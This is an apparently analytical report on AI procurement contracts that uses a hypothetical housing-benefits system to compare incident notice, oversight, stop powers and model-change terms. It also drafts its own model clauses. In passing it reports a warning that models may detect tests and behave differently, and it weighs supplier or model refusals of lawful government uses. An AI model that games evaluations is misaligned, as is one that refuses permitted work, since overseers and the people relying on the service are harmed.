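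American suppliers may also face a shorter deadline under a general rule on cyber incidents. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) reported that a government-wide rule on how contractors report incidents had reached its final stage, with a target publication date of September 2026. As proposed in 2023, the rule gave suppliers eight hours to report a security incident. It would not help the housing agency if the event is not a security incident.

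Article 73 of the AI Act requires the "provider", usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties apply only once the Act's high-risk rules are in force, so the agency has to check the same dates as before.

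Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the agency. The agency has its own duty under Article 26. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The Act separately requires a provider that corrects a non-conforming system to inform its users where applicable, and Article 13 of the model clauses makes a similar duty contractual. Neither text sets a deadline for that notice. On a literal reading of Article 13, the supplier might fix the system first and tell the agency afterwards. The refusals would then have stopped, but 450 households would not know that the system had wrongly refused them.

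At 75 extra wrongful refusals a week, each day of waiting adds about 11 wrongly refused households. The table assumes that the supplier knows about the fault, that the duty applies, and that the supplier waits as long as the text allows.

| Text | Trigger | Is suspicion enough? | Longest wait | Extra wrongful refusals in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA March draft | Security incident | Yes | 72 hours | 32 |
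| GSA final clause | Material violation of the clause | Not on the reported wording | 72 hours | 32 |
| GSA final clause | Material change that degrades performance | Not on the reported wording | 7 days | 75 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | A reasonably likely causal link is enough | 15 days in most cases | 161 |
| EU model clauses, Article 13 | System does not conform | Yes, if there is reason to think so | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
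| Australian cloud template | AI incident or hazard | Yes | Immediate | Few, if the supplier complies |
| UK Model Services Contract | Notifiable default | Awareness is required, though a likely delay also counts | 3 working days | 32 to 54 |

The UK range allows for a weekend. Delays can also add up along the supply chain. If the model's developer has 72 hours to tell the supplier and the supplier has another 72 hours to tell the agency, 64 households may receive a wrong decision before the agency learns of the incident.

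In the original housing case, though, nobody noticed the problem for six weeks, so none of these deadlines had started. They generally run from when somebody discovers, identifies or becomes aware of the problem. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save about 21 households from a wrongful refusal, while discovering the problem after one week instead of six would save 375. A short deadline can even discourage a supplier from looking closely, because the deadline won't start if the company doesn't measure refusals and so doesn't learn that they have quadrupled.

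The best answer is to require the supplier to watch for signs of trouble and report them. Rechecking a sample of decisions is the most reliable method, but it takes time. The total number of refusals is a cruder sign, but it is easy to collect, and a rise is visible without knowing which refusals are wrong. On the earlier assumption of 500 correct refusals a week, the update raises the total from about 525 to about 600.

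An alarm set at 585 refusals would have about a three in four chance of going off in the first week after the update, and a better than nine in ten chance by the end of the second. If the mix of claims varied only by chance, the alarm would go off falsely about once in twelve years. False alarms would be more common than that, because eligibility rules change and some months bring more ineligible claims. The alarm would also miss an update that made 75 more wrongful refusals and 75 more wrongful approvals, so it cannot replace the sample.

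### What the notice contains and what evidence survives

Once the agency hears of the problem, it has to find the affected claimants. The March GSA draft required a notice to give, as far as the supplier knew, the nature and scope of the incident, the data potentially affected, the immediate steps taken, a timeline for resolving it and measures to prevent a recurrence. That list is reasonable for a data theft, but for the housing case it lacks the date the fault began, the model version and the decisions the faulty version made.

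Without those details, the agency would have to recheck all 3,600 refusals from the six weeks to find the 600 wrongful ones. The search might be much shorter if the supplier could identify the claims that included the type of payslip the model misread. The agency also needs the list to tell claimants, since none of the reporting duties in the table requires anyone to inform them. A household that doesn't know its refusal was a mistake may miss the appeal deadline.

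Suppliers often object that they cannot describe a fault before they have investigated it. Article 73 sensibly addresses this by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The March draft's phrase "to the extent known at the time" has the same effect. A contract that demands a full explanation in the first notice gives the supplier a reason to delay sending it.

Evidence can be deleted while the parties are still arguing. The March draft required the supplier to keep relevant logs, forensic images and other traces for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, to support investigation by law enforcement. This duty probably would not have applied to the housing case. Even if it had, and the 90 days had run from the update, the agency would have had 48 days left when it noticed the problem. It would have had to recheck about 525 refusals a week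 to finish before the supplier could delete the records.

The EU clauses are better on this point. The supplier must keep the system's automatic logs for the duration of the agreement and hand them over when it ends. But this duty covers only logs under the supplier's control, which may exclude those of a developer that runs a rented model on its own servers. The logs must cover "events", but the clauses do not explicitly require them to include the documents the model read. Without those documents, a record that the system refused a claim at a particular time is of little use to someone who has to decide whether the refusal was correct.

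Australia's cloud template has clauses on logging capability, but its clauses on document retention are optional. An agency that buys a system to decide claims should normally include the retention clauses and specify how long it may need the documents for appeals.

The model is also evidence, because if the supplier replaces the faulty version and the developer then withdraws it, nobody can run the old claims through it again to find out what went wrong. The AI Act partly addresses this. While investigating a serious incident, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later assessment of the causes unless it first informs the authorities. The agency can still stop using a harmful model during the investigation. The supplier can keep a copy of the model and its settings for investigators, as long as the contract made someone responsible for keeping it.

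### How broad the trigger should be

The argument for a broad trigger for notice is that the supplier can detect problems the agencies miss. A supplier may serve ten agencies with the same model, and a fault that looks like a few odd cases to each agency can be obvious to the supplier. The supplier also knows about failed tests and warnings from the developer, which the agencies never see. If the contract requires notice only of confirmed harm, the supplier can withhold this information for weeks without breaching the contract.

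A narrow trigger also lets the supplier classify its own failures. Whether it calls a wrongful refusal an "incident", an "issue" or a "quality variation" can affect its reputation and perhaps its liability, so it has an incentive to choose the mildest label. The March GSA draft required the supplier to let officials "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification", but it did not require the supplier to tell the government about its own unclassified concerns.

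A broad trigger would take up buyers' time and attention. If the housing contract required a separate notice for every wrongful refusal, and the supplier could identify them all, the agency would receive about 1,300 notices a year from a system working within its limit. An official who opened 25 a week would soon stop reading them closely. The update would raise the number to 100 a week, and the extra notices might go unread. Suppliers worried about liability would probably add vague warnings so that they could later say they had told the buyer.

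There is little public evidence on how many notices such clauses produce. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, recorded 233 incidents for 2024, up 56% from the year before, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. That rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press attention. The total also reveals little about contract reporting, because one ordinary housing system would make more than five times that many wrongful refusals in a year, and hardly any would reach a newspaper.

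The objection is right about individual errors but much weaker against patterns. A payslip fault that affects 75 households a week needs only one notice, followed by updates. Hazards are also fewer than wrong outputs, provided the contract covers specific faults and excludes the general possibility that an AI system may make mistakes. The Australian combination of suspected incidents and hazards is therefore the best starting point among these texts. A buyer that adds the option on incorrect outputs should limit it to repeated or serious errors and ask for a regular summary of the rest.

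Even a narrower duty will produce some false alarms. For the housing agency, a false alarm might take a day of staff time, while missing a real fault for another week would leave 75 households without help they are entitled to. The agency should therefore accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one such week. A buyer whose system only suggests titles for internal memos could reasonably accept more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms.

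### A draft notification term

The following term would suit the housing contract. It uses the figures assumed above (2,500 claims a week and 525 normal refusals), which the parties would have to revise if the caseload changed.

> (1) The Supplier must notify the Buyer within 24 hours of knowing or suspecting that: (a) a security incident affects the System or its data; (b) a fault or change in the System, or in a model it uses, has caused or could cause wrong decisions about ten or more people; (c) a wrong decision has seriously harmed someone; or (d) the System has refused more than 585 claims in a week. (2) The Supplier must count refusals at the end of each week. (3) The first notice must give what the Supplier knows about the problem, when it began, the model version, the decisions affected and the steps taken. The Supplier must not delay the notice to find the cause, and must send missing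 details as it learns them. (4) The Supplier must keep for six months the inputs, outputs, logs, settings and model version needed to re-examine each decision. Once either party gives notice of a problem, the Supplier must keep those records for the affected decisions for two years, or until the last appeal ends if that is later. (5) The Supplier must list in a monthly report any other wrong decisions it knows of. (6) A notice is not an admission of breach.

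Suppose the new model goes live on a Monday and the alarm goes off at the end of that week. If the supplier takes the full 24 hours to notify the agency, about 86 extra households will have received a wrongful refusal by then. If the alarm goes off only after the second week, the number is about 161. Both figures are far below 450, but the refusals continue until somebody acts on the notice.

The ten-person threshold in the first paragraph keeps isolated mistakes out of the urgent notices. It applies to errors caused by the same fault or change, so the 25 unrelated errors in a normal week are not added together. A single serious case still requires a notice, because a family that loses its home should not have to wait until nine other people are affected.

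Keeping records for every decision creates a privacy risk, because the supplier will hold payslips and other personal documents for longer. Keeping them for six months is a compromise that leaves more than four months to investigate a problem that took six weeks to notice. The agency could reduce the risk by storing the documents itself and having the supplier keep only the logs and the model.

The duty to keep the model version will be the hardest part for a supplier that rents its model, because the developer may refuse to preserve an old version for one customer. The supplier should find out whether the developer will do so before it signs. If the developer refuses, the parties could agree on a fixed set of test claims, run it on every version before release and store the answers. The agency could then at least compare the old model's answers with the new one's after the developer withdraws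 the old model.

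## Human oversight, override and the power to stop the system

When the housing agency receives notice that the new model misreads payslips, the system is still wrongly refusing 100 households a week, and it will continue to do so until somebody acts. The agency's options depend on the powers the contract gives it, and on whether anyone has built the tools and trained the staff needed to use those powers.

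### Five separate powers

Contracts often put all of this under "human oversight", meaning arrangements that let people understand, monitor and intervene in a system's operation. That covers five powers, and a buyer can have some without the others:

- monitoring the system, for example by reading its logs or rechecking its decisions
- disregarding an output, as when a caseworker sees a proposed refusal and approves the claim instead
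- reversing an action, such as withdrawing a refusal letter that has already gone out and paying the arrears
- suspending the system, so that it decides no more claims
- forbidding a use, such as deciding claims from people who are fleeing violence at home.

"Override" usually covers both disregarding an output and reversing it, which need different tools. A caseworker can disregard an output only if there is a pause before it takes effect. If the system posts the decision letter immediately, the caseworker can only try to reverse the decision, which requires a record of everything that followed from it, perhaps including a message to the landlord and an entry in another agency's database. An override function cannot restore a tenancy that a family has already lost, and benefits law may allow only an official or a tribunal to change a decision once the claimant has received it.

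A short delay makes many reversals unnecessary. Suppose the housing system holds each refusal for two working days before sending it, and an alarm goes off on Friday evening. The agency can still cancel the refusals from Thursday and Friday, which include about 40 of that week's 100 wrongful ones. Approvals need no delay, so approved claimants wait no longer than before.

### Who gets each power, and who builds the tools

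Article 7 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses covers override in the most detail. Before delivery, the supplier must build in measures that let the people assigned to oversee the system understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" any output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The measures must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

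The supplier must provide these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". Annex F, where the parties can list specific measures, is optional and blank. But the supplier's technical documentation must include an assessment of which oversight measures the system needs, and the instructions for use must describe them. The agency could ask bidders for that assessment and copy the useful parts into Annex F.

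Article 7 also leaves out the oversight measures that the buyer should carry out, which would include staffing. It provides for oversight through "either one or both of the following types of measures", but then describes only what the supplier must do. The matching sentence in the AI Act lists two types: measures that the provider builds into the system, and measures that the provider identifies for the user (here, the buyer) to carry out.

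Article 26 of the Act partly makes up for this. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency has these duties whatever its contract requires of the supplier.

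The Digital Transformation Agency's cloud template covers stopping and overriding in different clauses. Clauses 38.4 and 44.5, one for each use case, provide for a circuit breaker to "intervene or disengage the AI System". The buyer can operate it, and the supplier must trigger it if there is an AI incident or hazard. The EU clauses do not expressly require this of the supplier, although its duty to take immediate corrective action might sometimes require a stop.

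The Australian template has weaker requirements for individual decisions. It has clauses on human oversight, but the duty to equip the buyer's staff to override the system is optional, as are the clauses on user instructions and training. An agency that left out all of these could still have a reliable way to stop the whole system, but its caseworkers might not know how to correct a single decision.

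GSA's March draft required the supplier to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", but did not describe an override function or a stop button. It was much more specific about what officials should be able to see. A system that reasoned in steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent had to summarise the steps between input and output, explain why it sent a task to one model rather than another, and show its sources with links and relevant excerpts. In the housing case, a caseworker who sees the payslip next to the income figure could quickly spot a misreading.

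A summary can also leave out the mistake. It might show that a claimant's income is above the limit but not that the model read a yearly figure as a monthly one. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, commenters at a public session on the June draft warned that summaries alone may give a false sense of security, and preferred access to the unsummarised reasoning. But a caseworker cannot read a long record for each of 600 refusals a week. The contract should provide summaries with excerpts for caseworkers and the full record for investigators. Will's account of the final GSA clause does not mention a duty to summarise these steps, so an agency that wants one should check its contract and add the duty to the order if it is missing.

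The final clause strengthens the government's power to suspend use, which it may now do "at any time". A supplier cannot resist by arguing that it has already fixed the performance problems, and the agency can act on a suspicion. Termination is slower. Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate for cause.

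An agency with a right to suspend use also needs a practical way to do it. If the claims software calls the language model automatically, someone has to build a switch and tell the agency where it is. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the supplier must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. The agency could argue that this includes a switch, but specifying one in the order would be safer.

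The UK's general-purpose terms focus on keeping the service running. The Model Services Contract gives the buyer step-in rights, which allow it to take over part of the service or bring in another company after certain serious failures or in an emergency. Under the Crown Commercial Service's framework terms, a buyer that has the right to terminate can instead suspend all or part of the contract and get the service elsewhere in the meantime. These provisions cover who does the work during a stop, which Article 7 leaves to the agency. But they don't give a caseworker a way to change a decision, so the agency has to put an override function in the specification.

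| Power | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template | GSA clause | UK general terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Buyer's staff, with tools the supplier builds | Buyer for its own refinements (Use Case 1); supplier (Use Case 2) | Government, through its own automated tests | Buyer, through the indicators it sets |
| Disregard an output | Buyer's staff, with tools the supplier builds | Buyer's staff; the supplier's duty to equip them is optional | March draft: a general means of intervention | Only if the specification provides it |
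| Reverse an action | Covers the output, not its later effects | Buyer should specify | Buyer should specify | Buyer should specify |
| Suspend the system | Buyer's staff, with a stop procedure the supplier builds | Buyer may; supplier must after an incident or hazard | Government, at any time | Buyer, after serious failures or where it could terminate |
| Forbid a use | Both parties, when they define the intended purpose | Buyer, through a ban on certain AI systems | Supplier, through policies that don't conflict with the clause | Both parties, in the specification |

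### When stopping the system does harm

A train is usually in a safe state once it has stopped at a station. Article 7 does not define a safe state for other systems, and a benefits system that stops can do more harm than one that makes mistakes.

Suppose the housing agency stops its system for a week and has nobody to decide claims by hand. About 2,000 households entitled to help then wait a week longer for it. If the system had kept running, it would have wrongly refused 75 more households than usual. Measured in weeks without help, the stop does as much harm as those 75 refusals would if each took almost 27 weeks to correct. The stop would do far more harm if the same software also released monthly payments for claims already approved and the stop cut those off too.

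The Australian duty on suppliers makes this a practical problem. In a normal week the system wrongly refuses 25 households, and each refusal is a harm from the use of AI. If every AI incident required the supplier to disengage the system, it would hardly ever run. Correcting a single decision also counts as a way to "intervene", so the supplier might not have to stop the system, but the parties could disagree about when a correction is enough. The broad trigger works well for notices but not for stops, because an unnecessary stop delays help for 2,000 households.

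There is a good argument, however, for making some kind of stop mandatory. The supplier may have to give the agency credits for downtime, and the agency may already have a backlog, so both may have reasons to wait another week for better data, while 75 more households are affected. If they agree in advance on what triggers a stop, nobody has to make an unwelcome decision under pressure.

The parties can keep the mandatory trigger and limit what it stops. When the alarm goes off, the housing system could continue to approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. After the update, about 1,900 approvals a week would still go out on time, and caseworkers would decide the other 600. At 20 minutes each, those would take 200 hours, or about six people working a 35-hour week. Deciding all 2,500 claims by hand would take about 24 people.

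This partial stop works because the payslip fault causes wrongful refusals. It would not help with a fault that caused wrongful approvals, and if an intruder had altered the model, the agency should stop the whole system. If the supplier has kept a working copy of the previous model, the agency could also go back to that, which is probably the quickest option.

Even a partial stop needs six people who know the housing rules. An agency that dismissed its claims team after buying the system may be unable to use even a strong right to suspend it. The staff who recheck samples of decisions under the accuracy term could be the start of a team to handle claims during a stop, since they already decide claims without the system.

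### A reviewer with 30 seconds per file

The agency might instead try to prevent errors by having a person confirm every decision. At 30 seconds per file, reviewing 2,500 claims a week takes about 21 hours, which is less than one full-time job. But 30 seconds is only enough to read the recommendation and click, and a reviewer who never opens the payslip cannot know that the model misread it. The arrangement may still look adequate, because the supplier has built the override button and a person makes each decision.

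*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable" because of a poor interface or too little time. It recommends that buyers specify which decisions need human confirmation, how staff can override or disable the system, where unusual cases go and who has which controls. The paper is conceptual, so it does not test whether buyers who follow this advice catch more errors.

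Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors even when they have much more time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ordinary advice from ChatGPT, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The average score was about 85% with the ordinary advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

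If the doctors who received flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases without planted errors, they scored only about 62% on the rest. So they did not simply copy the advice, but its errors still misled them often. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, 25 times as long as the housing reviewer. The trial was small and involved another profession, so it cannot show how many payslip errors a caseworker would catch. But its results make it hard to believe that 30 seconds and a training course would be enough.

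*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that people who oversee AI systems need guidance on when to override them.

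A reviewer sees one file at a time, so each refusal of a self-employed claimant may look reasonable even if the system refuses far too many of them. Only a comparison across many files would reveal the problem. Individual review therefore cannot replace the group error rates in the accuracy term.

To bring the rate of wrongful refusals back from 4% to 1%, the housing reviewers would have to catch three out of every four wrongful refusals. They are more likely to do that if they review only proposed refusals. After the update, one in six of those is wrong, compared with one in 25 of all decisions, and people tend to pay less attention when they almost never find an error. Reviewing only refusals also leaves more time for each case. With 100 hours a week, the agency's staff can spend ten minutes on each of 600 refusals, but less than two and a half minutes on each of 2,500 claims.

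The agency also needs to know whether the review is working. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires the system to log its recommendation and the final human decision. If caseworkers suddenly start overturning four times as many refusals, the log is an early warning that the model has changed. A log with almost no overrides is harder to interpret, since the system may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving everything. To find out which, the agency can mix in some files it knows the system got wrong and count how many the reviewers correct.

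### A draft oversight term

The following term uses the same caseload as the accuracy and notification terms above.

> (1) The Supplier must provide controls that let the Buyer: (a) see the reasons for each proposed refusal and the parts of the documents the System relied on; (b) change a decision before it takes effect; (c) stop all refusals while approvals continue; and (d) stop the whole System within 15 minutes. (2) The System must hold each refusal for two working days before sending it. (3) A party must stop all refusals as soon as it knows that the System has refused more than 585 claims in a week, or has good reason to believe that one fault has caused ten or more wrong refusals. The Buyer's staff must then decide those claims. (4) A party must stop the whole System if it suspects that an intruder has altered it, or if stopping refusals would not contain the harm. (5) A stop must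 not interrupt payments on claims the Buyer has already approved. Only the Buyer may restart what a party has stopped. (6) The Buyer must keep enough trained staff to decide 600 claims a week, at an average of 20 minutes each. (7) Twice a year, the parties must practise stopping refusals for a week. The Buyer must include 40 files in which the System has made a known error. If staff correct fewer than 30, the Buyer must change their training, time or tools and repeat the test. (8) A stop made in good faith under this term is not a breach and does not count as downtime.

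If the alarm goes off at the end of the first week after the update, about 60 of the 100 wrongful refusals have already gone out. The two-day hold has kept back the other 40, and under the partial stop caseworkers recheck those, along with every refusal the system proposes from then on, before claimants receive them. The agency still has to find and correct the 60 that went out.

Stopping refusals will sometimes be unnecessary, especially when a change in the housing rules makes more people ineligible. It adds about 200 hours of work a week, and some claimants wait longer for a correct refusal. These drawbacks are acceptable here, although an agency with frequent rule changes would need to adjust the threshold whenever they change.

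The test of 40 files matches the need to catch three errors out of four. A team that catches 90% of errors will almost never fail it, and one that catches half will pass only about once in 900 tests. Practising for a whole week keeps the planted files to a small share of the work, so reviewers can't assume that most files contain an error. The test files should also look like real claims to the system. One commenter at the GSA session warned that models may detect a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

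The agency's lawyers may object to the staffing duty because it gives the supplier a defence. If the agency has only two caseworkers when the alarm goes off, the supplier can blame the agency for the backlog. The agency could put the duty in an internal policy instead, but a supplier deciding on a Friday evening whether to stop refusals will hesitate if it doubts that anyone will decide those claims on Monday. A commitment in the contract also makes it harder for the agency to cut the team quietly in the next budget.

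### Who may refuse a use

Suppliers sometimes want to prevent a use that the buyer wants. AI companies publish usage policies that rule out certain tasks, and they train their models to decline some requests. GSA's March draft tried to limit this by prohibiting refusals based on the discretionary policies of the supplier or the model provider.

The draft appeared soon after a public dispute over the same question. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the Department of Defense had reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Federal agencies then received an order to stop using the company's technology.

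The government has a serious argument against letting suppliers prohibit lawful uses. Elected officials, legislatures and courts decide what an agency may lawfully do, and a private company has no mandate to do so. An agency also needs tools it can rely on. If a supplier could prohibit a lawful task partway through a contract, a change in company policy could interrupt a public service, and the agency might have no other system ready.

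Suppliers can reply that a lawful use may still be a bad idea. They have tested the model and may know that it is unreliable at a particular task. The law may also not have caught up with what a new system can do, so "any lawful purpose" could include uses that no legislature has considered. A company that has to accept every lawful use may prefer not to sell to the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticised the whole clause on similar grounds in its comments on the GSA draft. It warned that the clause would discourage the most capable AI providers from taking part and set precedents that future administrations of any party could exploit.

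The March rule was also narrower than the dispute suggested. It did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numerical settings learned in training. It therefore applied more clearly to usage policies and added filters than to refusals that the model had learned. An official who saw the system decline a request might not have been able to tell which of these had caused it. The parties to an individual order could also agree to revise the part of the clause that contained the rule, so an agency could have accepted some of a supplier's restrictions.

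*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA dropped the rule in June. The narrower licence in that draft also covered only commercially available features. The final clause overrides only terms that conflict with it, so a usage policy on something the clause doesn't mention may still apply.

This could help or harm the housing claimants. If the developer's policy prohibits refusing public benefits without human review, it may be the only rule that keeps a caseworker involved, and the March draft might have overridden it. But if a filter blocks documents describing violence, the model could fail to process a police report from a claimant who has fled an abusive partner. The claims software would then record her application as incomplete, and she would lose help because of a restriction that nobody at the agency knew about.

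The agency can deal with most of this before it signs. It should ask for a list of every policy and filter that could stop the system from handling a claim, and require the supplier to promise that no other restriction will prevent the intended use. The agency can describe that use in Annex A of the EU clauses, or in Item 15 of the Australian template, the statement of purpose. These steps would be enough for most housing claims, as long as the contract also requires the system to send any claim it declines to handle to a caseworker the same day, and never to record it as refused. They would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the two sides disagreed about who should have the final say.

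## Notice and approval of changes to the model

Alarms and stop controls limit the harm after a faulty update goes live. If the housing agency had been told about the update a few weeks earlier and had tested it on old claims, it could have found the fault before the new model wrongly refused anyone.

### What can change

Replacing the model is the most obvious way to alter the system's decisions, but there are at least six:

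- The developer releases a new version of the model and the supplier switches to it.
- The developer adjusts the model without changing its name, which engineers call a silent update.
- The supplier changes the routing, meaning the rules that decide which model handles which claim. To save money, it might send short claims to a smaller model.
- The supplier rewrites the system instructions, the standing text that goes to the model with every claim. One new sentence about unclear income could raise refusals as much as a new model would.
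- The supplier connects a new tool or data source, such as a different database of local rents.
- The supplier hires a new subcontractor, perhaps a firm that scans payslips at a lower resolution.

A contract that requires notice of "new model versions" does not cover other kinds of change. Developers commonly offer a model both as a dated version, which is meant to stay fixed, and under a general name that points to the newest version. If a supplier uses the general name, the model can change without the supplier doing anything.

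Errors can also rise when nobody has changed the system. If a large local employer adopts a new payslip layout, the model may misread it, and a duty to report changes to the system would not help the agency.

### Five rights of different value

Notice after the fact helps the agency find the people affected, but it comes too late to prevent the first wrongful refusals.

Advance notice lets the agency put extra staff on refusals from the new model's first day. To find out whether the new model is worse, the agency also needs a test period in which it can run that model while still using the old one to decide real claims.

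A right to approve changes lets the agency reject a new model that fails the test. This right is of little use unless the agency also has the right to keep using the old model, because once the old model is gone, the agency must either use the model it rejected or decide 2,500 claims a week by hand.

The right to stay on an existing version of the model is also the hardest to obtain. If the supplier runs its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained weights), it can promise to keep that copy for the whole contract. A supplier that rents a model can safely promise to keep a version only until the developer withdraws it. An old version may lack security fixes, so a buyer shouldn't want to keep it forever.

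### What the texts provide

The European Commission's clauses for high-risk AI define a substantial modification as an unplanned change after delivery that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the supplier must update the technical documents and carry out a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the legal requirements. The buyer may also audit the system, but the supplier doesn't have to warn the buyer beforehand.

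The housing update might not count as a substantial modification. It affects compliance if the contract sets a 2% limit on wrongful refusals, but perhaps not if the accuracy annex is blank. The supplier also has to test the new model to find out, so a supplier that doesn't test may honestly believe the change is routine. And a change is not "unplanned" if the supplier listed it in the original assessment, which could include a statement that the supplier will replace the language model from time to time. The agency should accept such an entry only if the supplier specifies what may change and how far the error rates may move.

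For systems that decide on public benefits, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the new conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. If the agency substantially modifies the system, for example by retraining the model for a new purpose, it can become the provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on the provider's duties.

In the United States, GSA's March draft required the supplier to use "reasonable effort" to provide the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one, so that the government had time to test. The supplier also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider or materially changing an existing one. The seven-day notice of changes that worsened bias, safeguards or performance had to describe the change, its purpose, the supplier's evaluation of it and any new limitations.

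The June draft added 30 days' notice of any planned material change, including a change of model or developer. The March draft already had the same test periods and required only reasonable effort, although the law firm PilieroMazza described the June version of this duty as far less burdensome than before.

According to Zava, the final clause keeps the 30-day and 15-day periods, still subject to reasonable efforts. Will reported that the seven-day notice also remains. Neither mentions the June draft's 30 days' notice of planned changes, so an agency that wants this notice should check the contract for it and add it to the order if it is missing.

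The test period has gaps even where the supplier makes every effort. The March draft didn't define "major" or "minor", and developers choose version numbers partly for marketing reasons. The duty also applied only to a successor model, so if the housing supplier had rewritten the system instructions or connected a new rent database, the agency would have had no right to test the result first. A serious fall in performance would still have required a notice afterwards.

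Software that an agency already uses can gain AI functions the agency never asked for. Memorandum M-25-22 addresses this by telling federal agencies to have their suppliers notify them before adding new AI enhancements, features or components. A newer version of a model already in the system may not count as a new component, so the agency's contract should say that it does and how many days in advance the supplier must give notice.

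The cloud template from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets the buyer veto a narrow set of changes. The supplier needs approval for any change that would take the underlying model outside the agreed requirements, such as its country of origin. The buyer could therefore block a move to a model from a country it has ruled out, but not the housing update, in which the same developer replaced one version with another. The buyer could cover updates like that by listing the exact model version among the agreed requirements.

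Two details of the Australian template need a lawyer's attention. First, the template covers the underlying model in clause 38.2 for Use Case 1 and clause 44.3 for Use Case 2. Before signing, the buyer should check that every cross-reference in the clauses it keeps still points to a clause in the contract, because an approval duty that depends on a deleted clause may be hard to enforce. Second, clause 32.5 deals separately with "continuous modifications", so the buyer should make clear that a change of model needs approval even if the supplier delivers it as routine maintenance.

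Under the general change procedure in the UK's Model Services Contract, the supplier can make an "operational change" alone if the change doesn't, among other things, adversely affect the output of the services. Other changes need the buyer's agreement. An update that quadruples wrongful refusals is not operational, but the supplier has to classify it before it goes live and may not expect it to have any effect. The buyer should therefore state in the contract that a change to the model is never operational. The Crown Commercial Service's framework terms require written agreement to vary the contract, but a supplier can replace a model without changing the contract's wording.

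| Text | Notice before the change | Time to test | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | None | None, but an audit after a substantial modification | None |
| Australian cloud template | When the change needs approval | Optional acceptance tests, if the buyer extends them to updates | If the model would no longer meet agreed requirements |
| GSA final clause | When a third party withdraws a model | 30 or 15 days, with reasonable efforts | None reported, but the government may suspend use |
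| M-25-22 | Before new AI features or components | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |
| UK Model Services Contract | For changes that are not operational | If the parties agree on it | For changes that are not operational |

None of these texts expressly guarantees that the buyer can keep the old version. Under the Australian and British approval rules, the buyer may be able to keep it for a while by withholding approval.

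### How much time a retirement notice leaves

When a developer withdraws a model, the developer's notice period limits what the supplier can offer. Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, and recommended a successor.

Under the final GSA clause, a supplier that rents its model has five business days to pass on such news. If the housing supplier had used this model and taken the full five days, the agency would have heard on 7 October, with 54 days left. A 30-day test of the successor, started at once, would end with 24 days to spare. If the successor failed, the supplier would have to find another model without enough time for a second 30-day test. Zava has also argued for a "warm fallback", a second option that is ready to take over, and the housing agency would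 need to arrange one before the first test began.

The retiring version has the date 29 September 2025 in its name, so it lasted about 14 months. If every version lasted that long, a supplier that started a four-year contract on a new version would have to replace the model three times. The agency should treat these replacements as a normal part of the contract and set aside staff time to test each new version.

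Developers can also withdraw testing tools. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard and interface, which customers use to test models, for the same day in November. An agency that relied on a developer's tool could have to rebuild its test during the weeks when it needed to run it.

A developer's retirement notice is no help with a silent update, because the developer hasn't withdrawn anything.

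### What industry objects to

The most serious objection is that suppliers can't pass on warnings they never receive. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a company using someone else's model has no leverage to demand advance notice from the developer, and often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. GovWin IQ made a similar point about small firms whose AI platforms update frequently.

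A small supplier can't give advance notice of an unannounced update, and it would be unfair to hold it in breach for failing to predict one. But this is a weaker reason to excuse the supplier from noticing the update once it has happened. The supplier can use a dated version of the model where the developer offers one. It can also run the same 500 old claims through the system every night and compare the answers with those from the night before. The housing update raised refusals by three in every hundred claims, so at least 15 of the 500 should switch from approval to refusal. Some answers may switch by chance even when the model stays the same, but the supplier would soon learn how many to expect.

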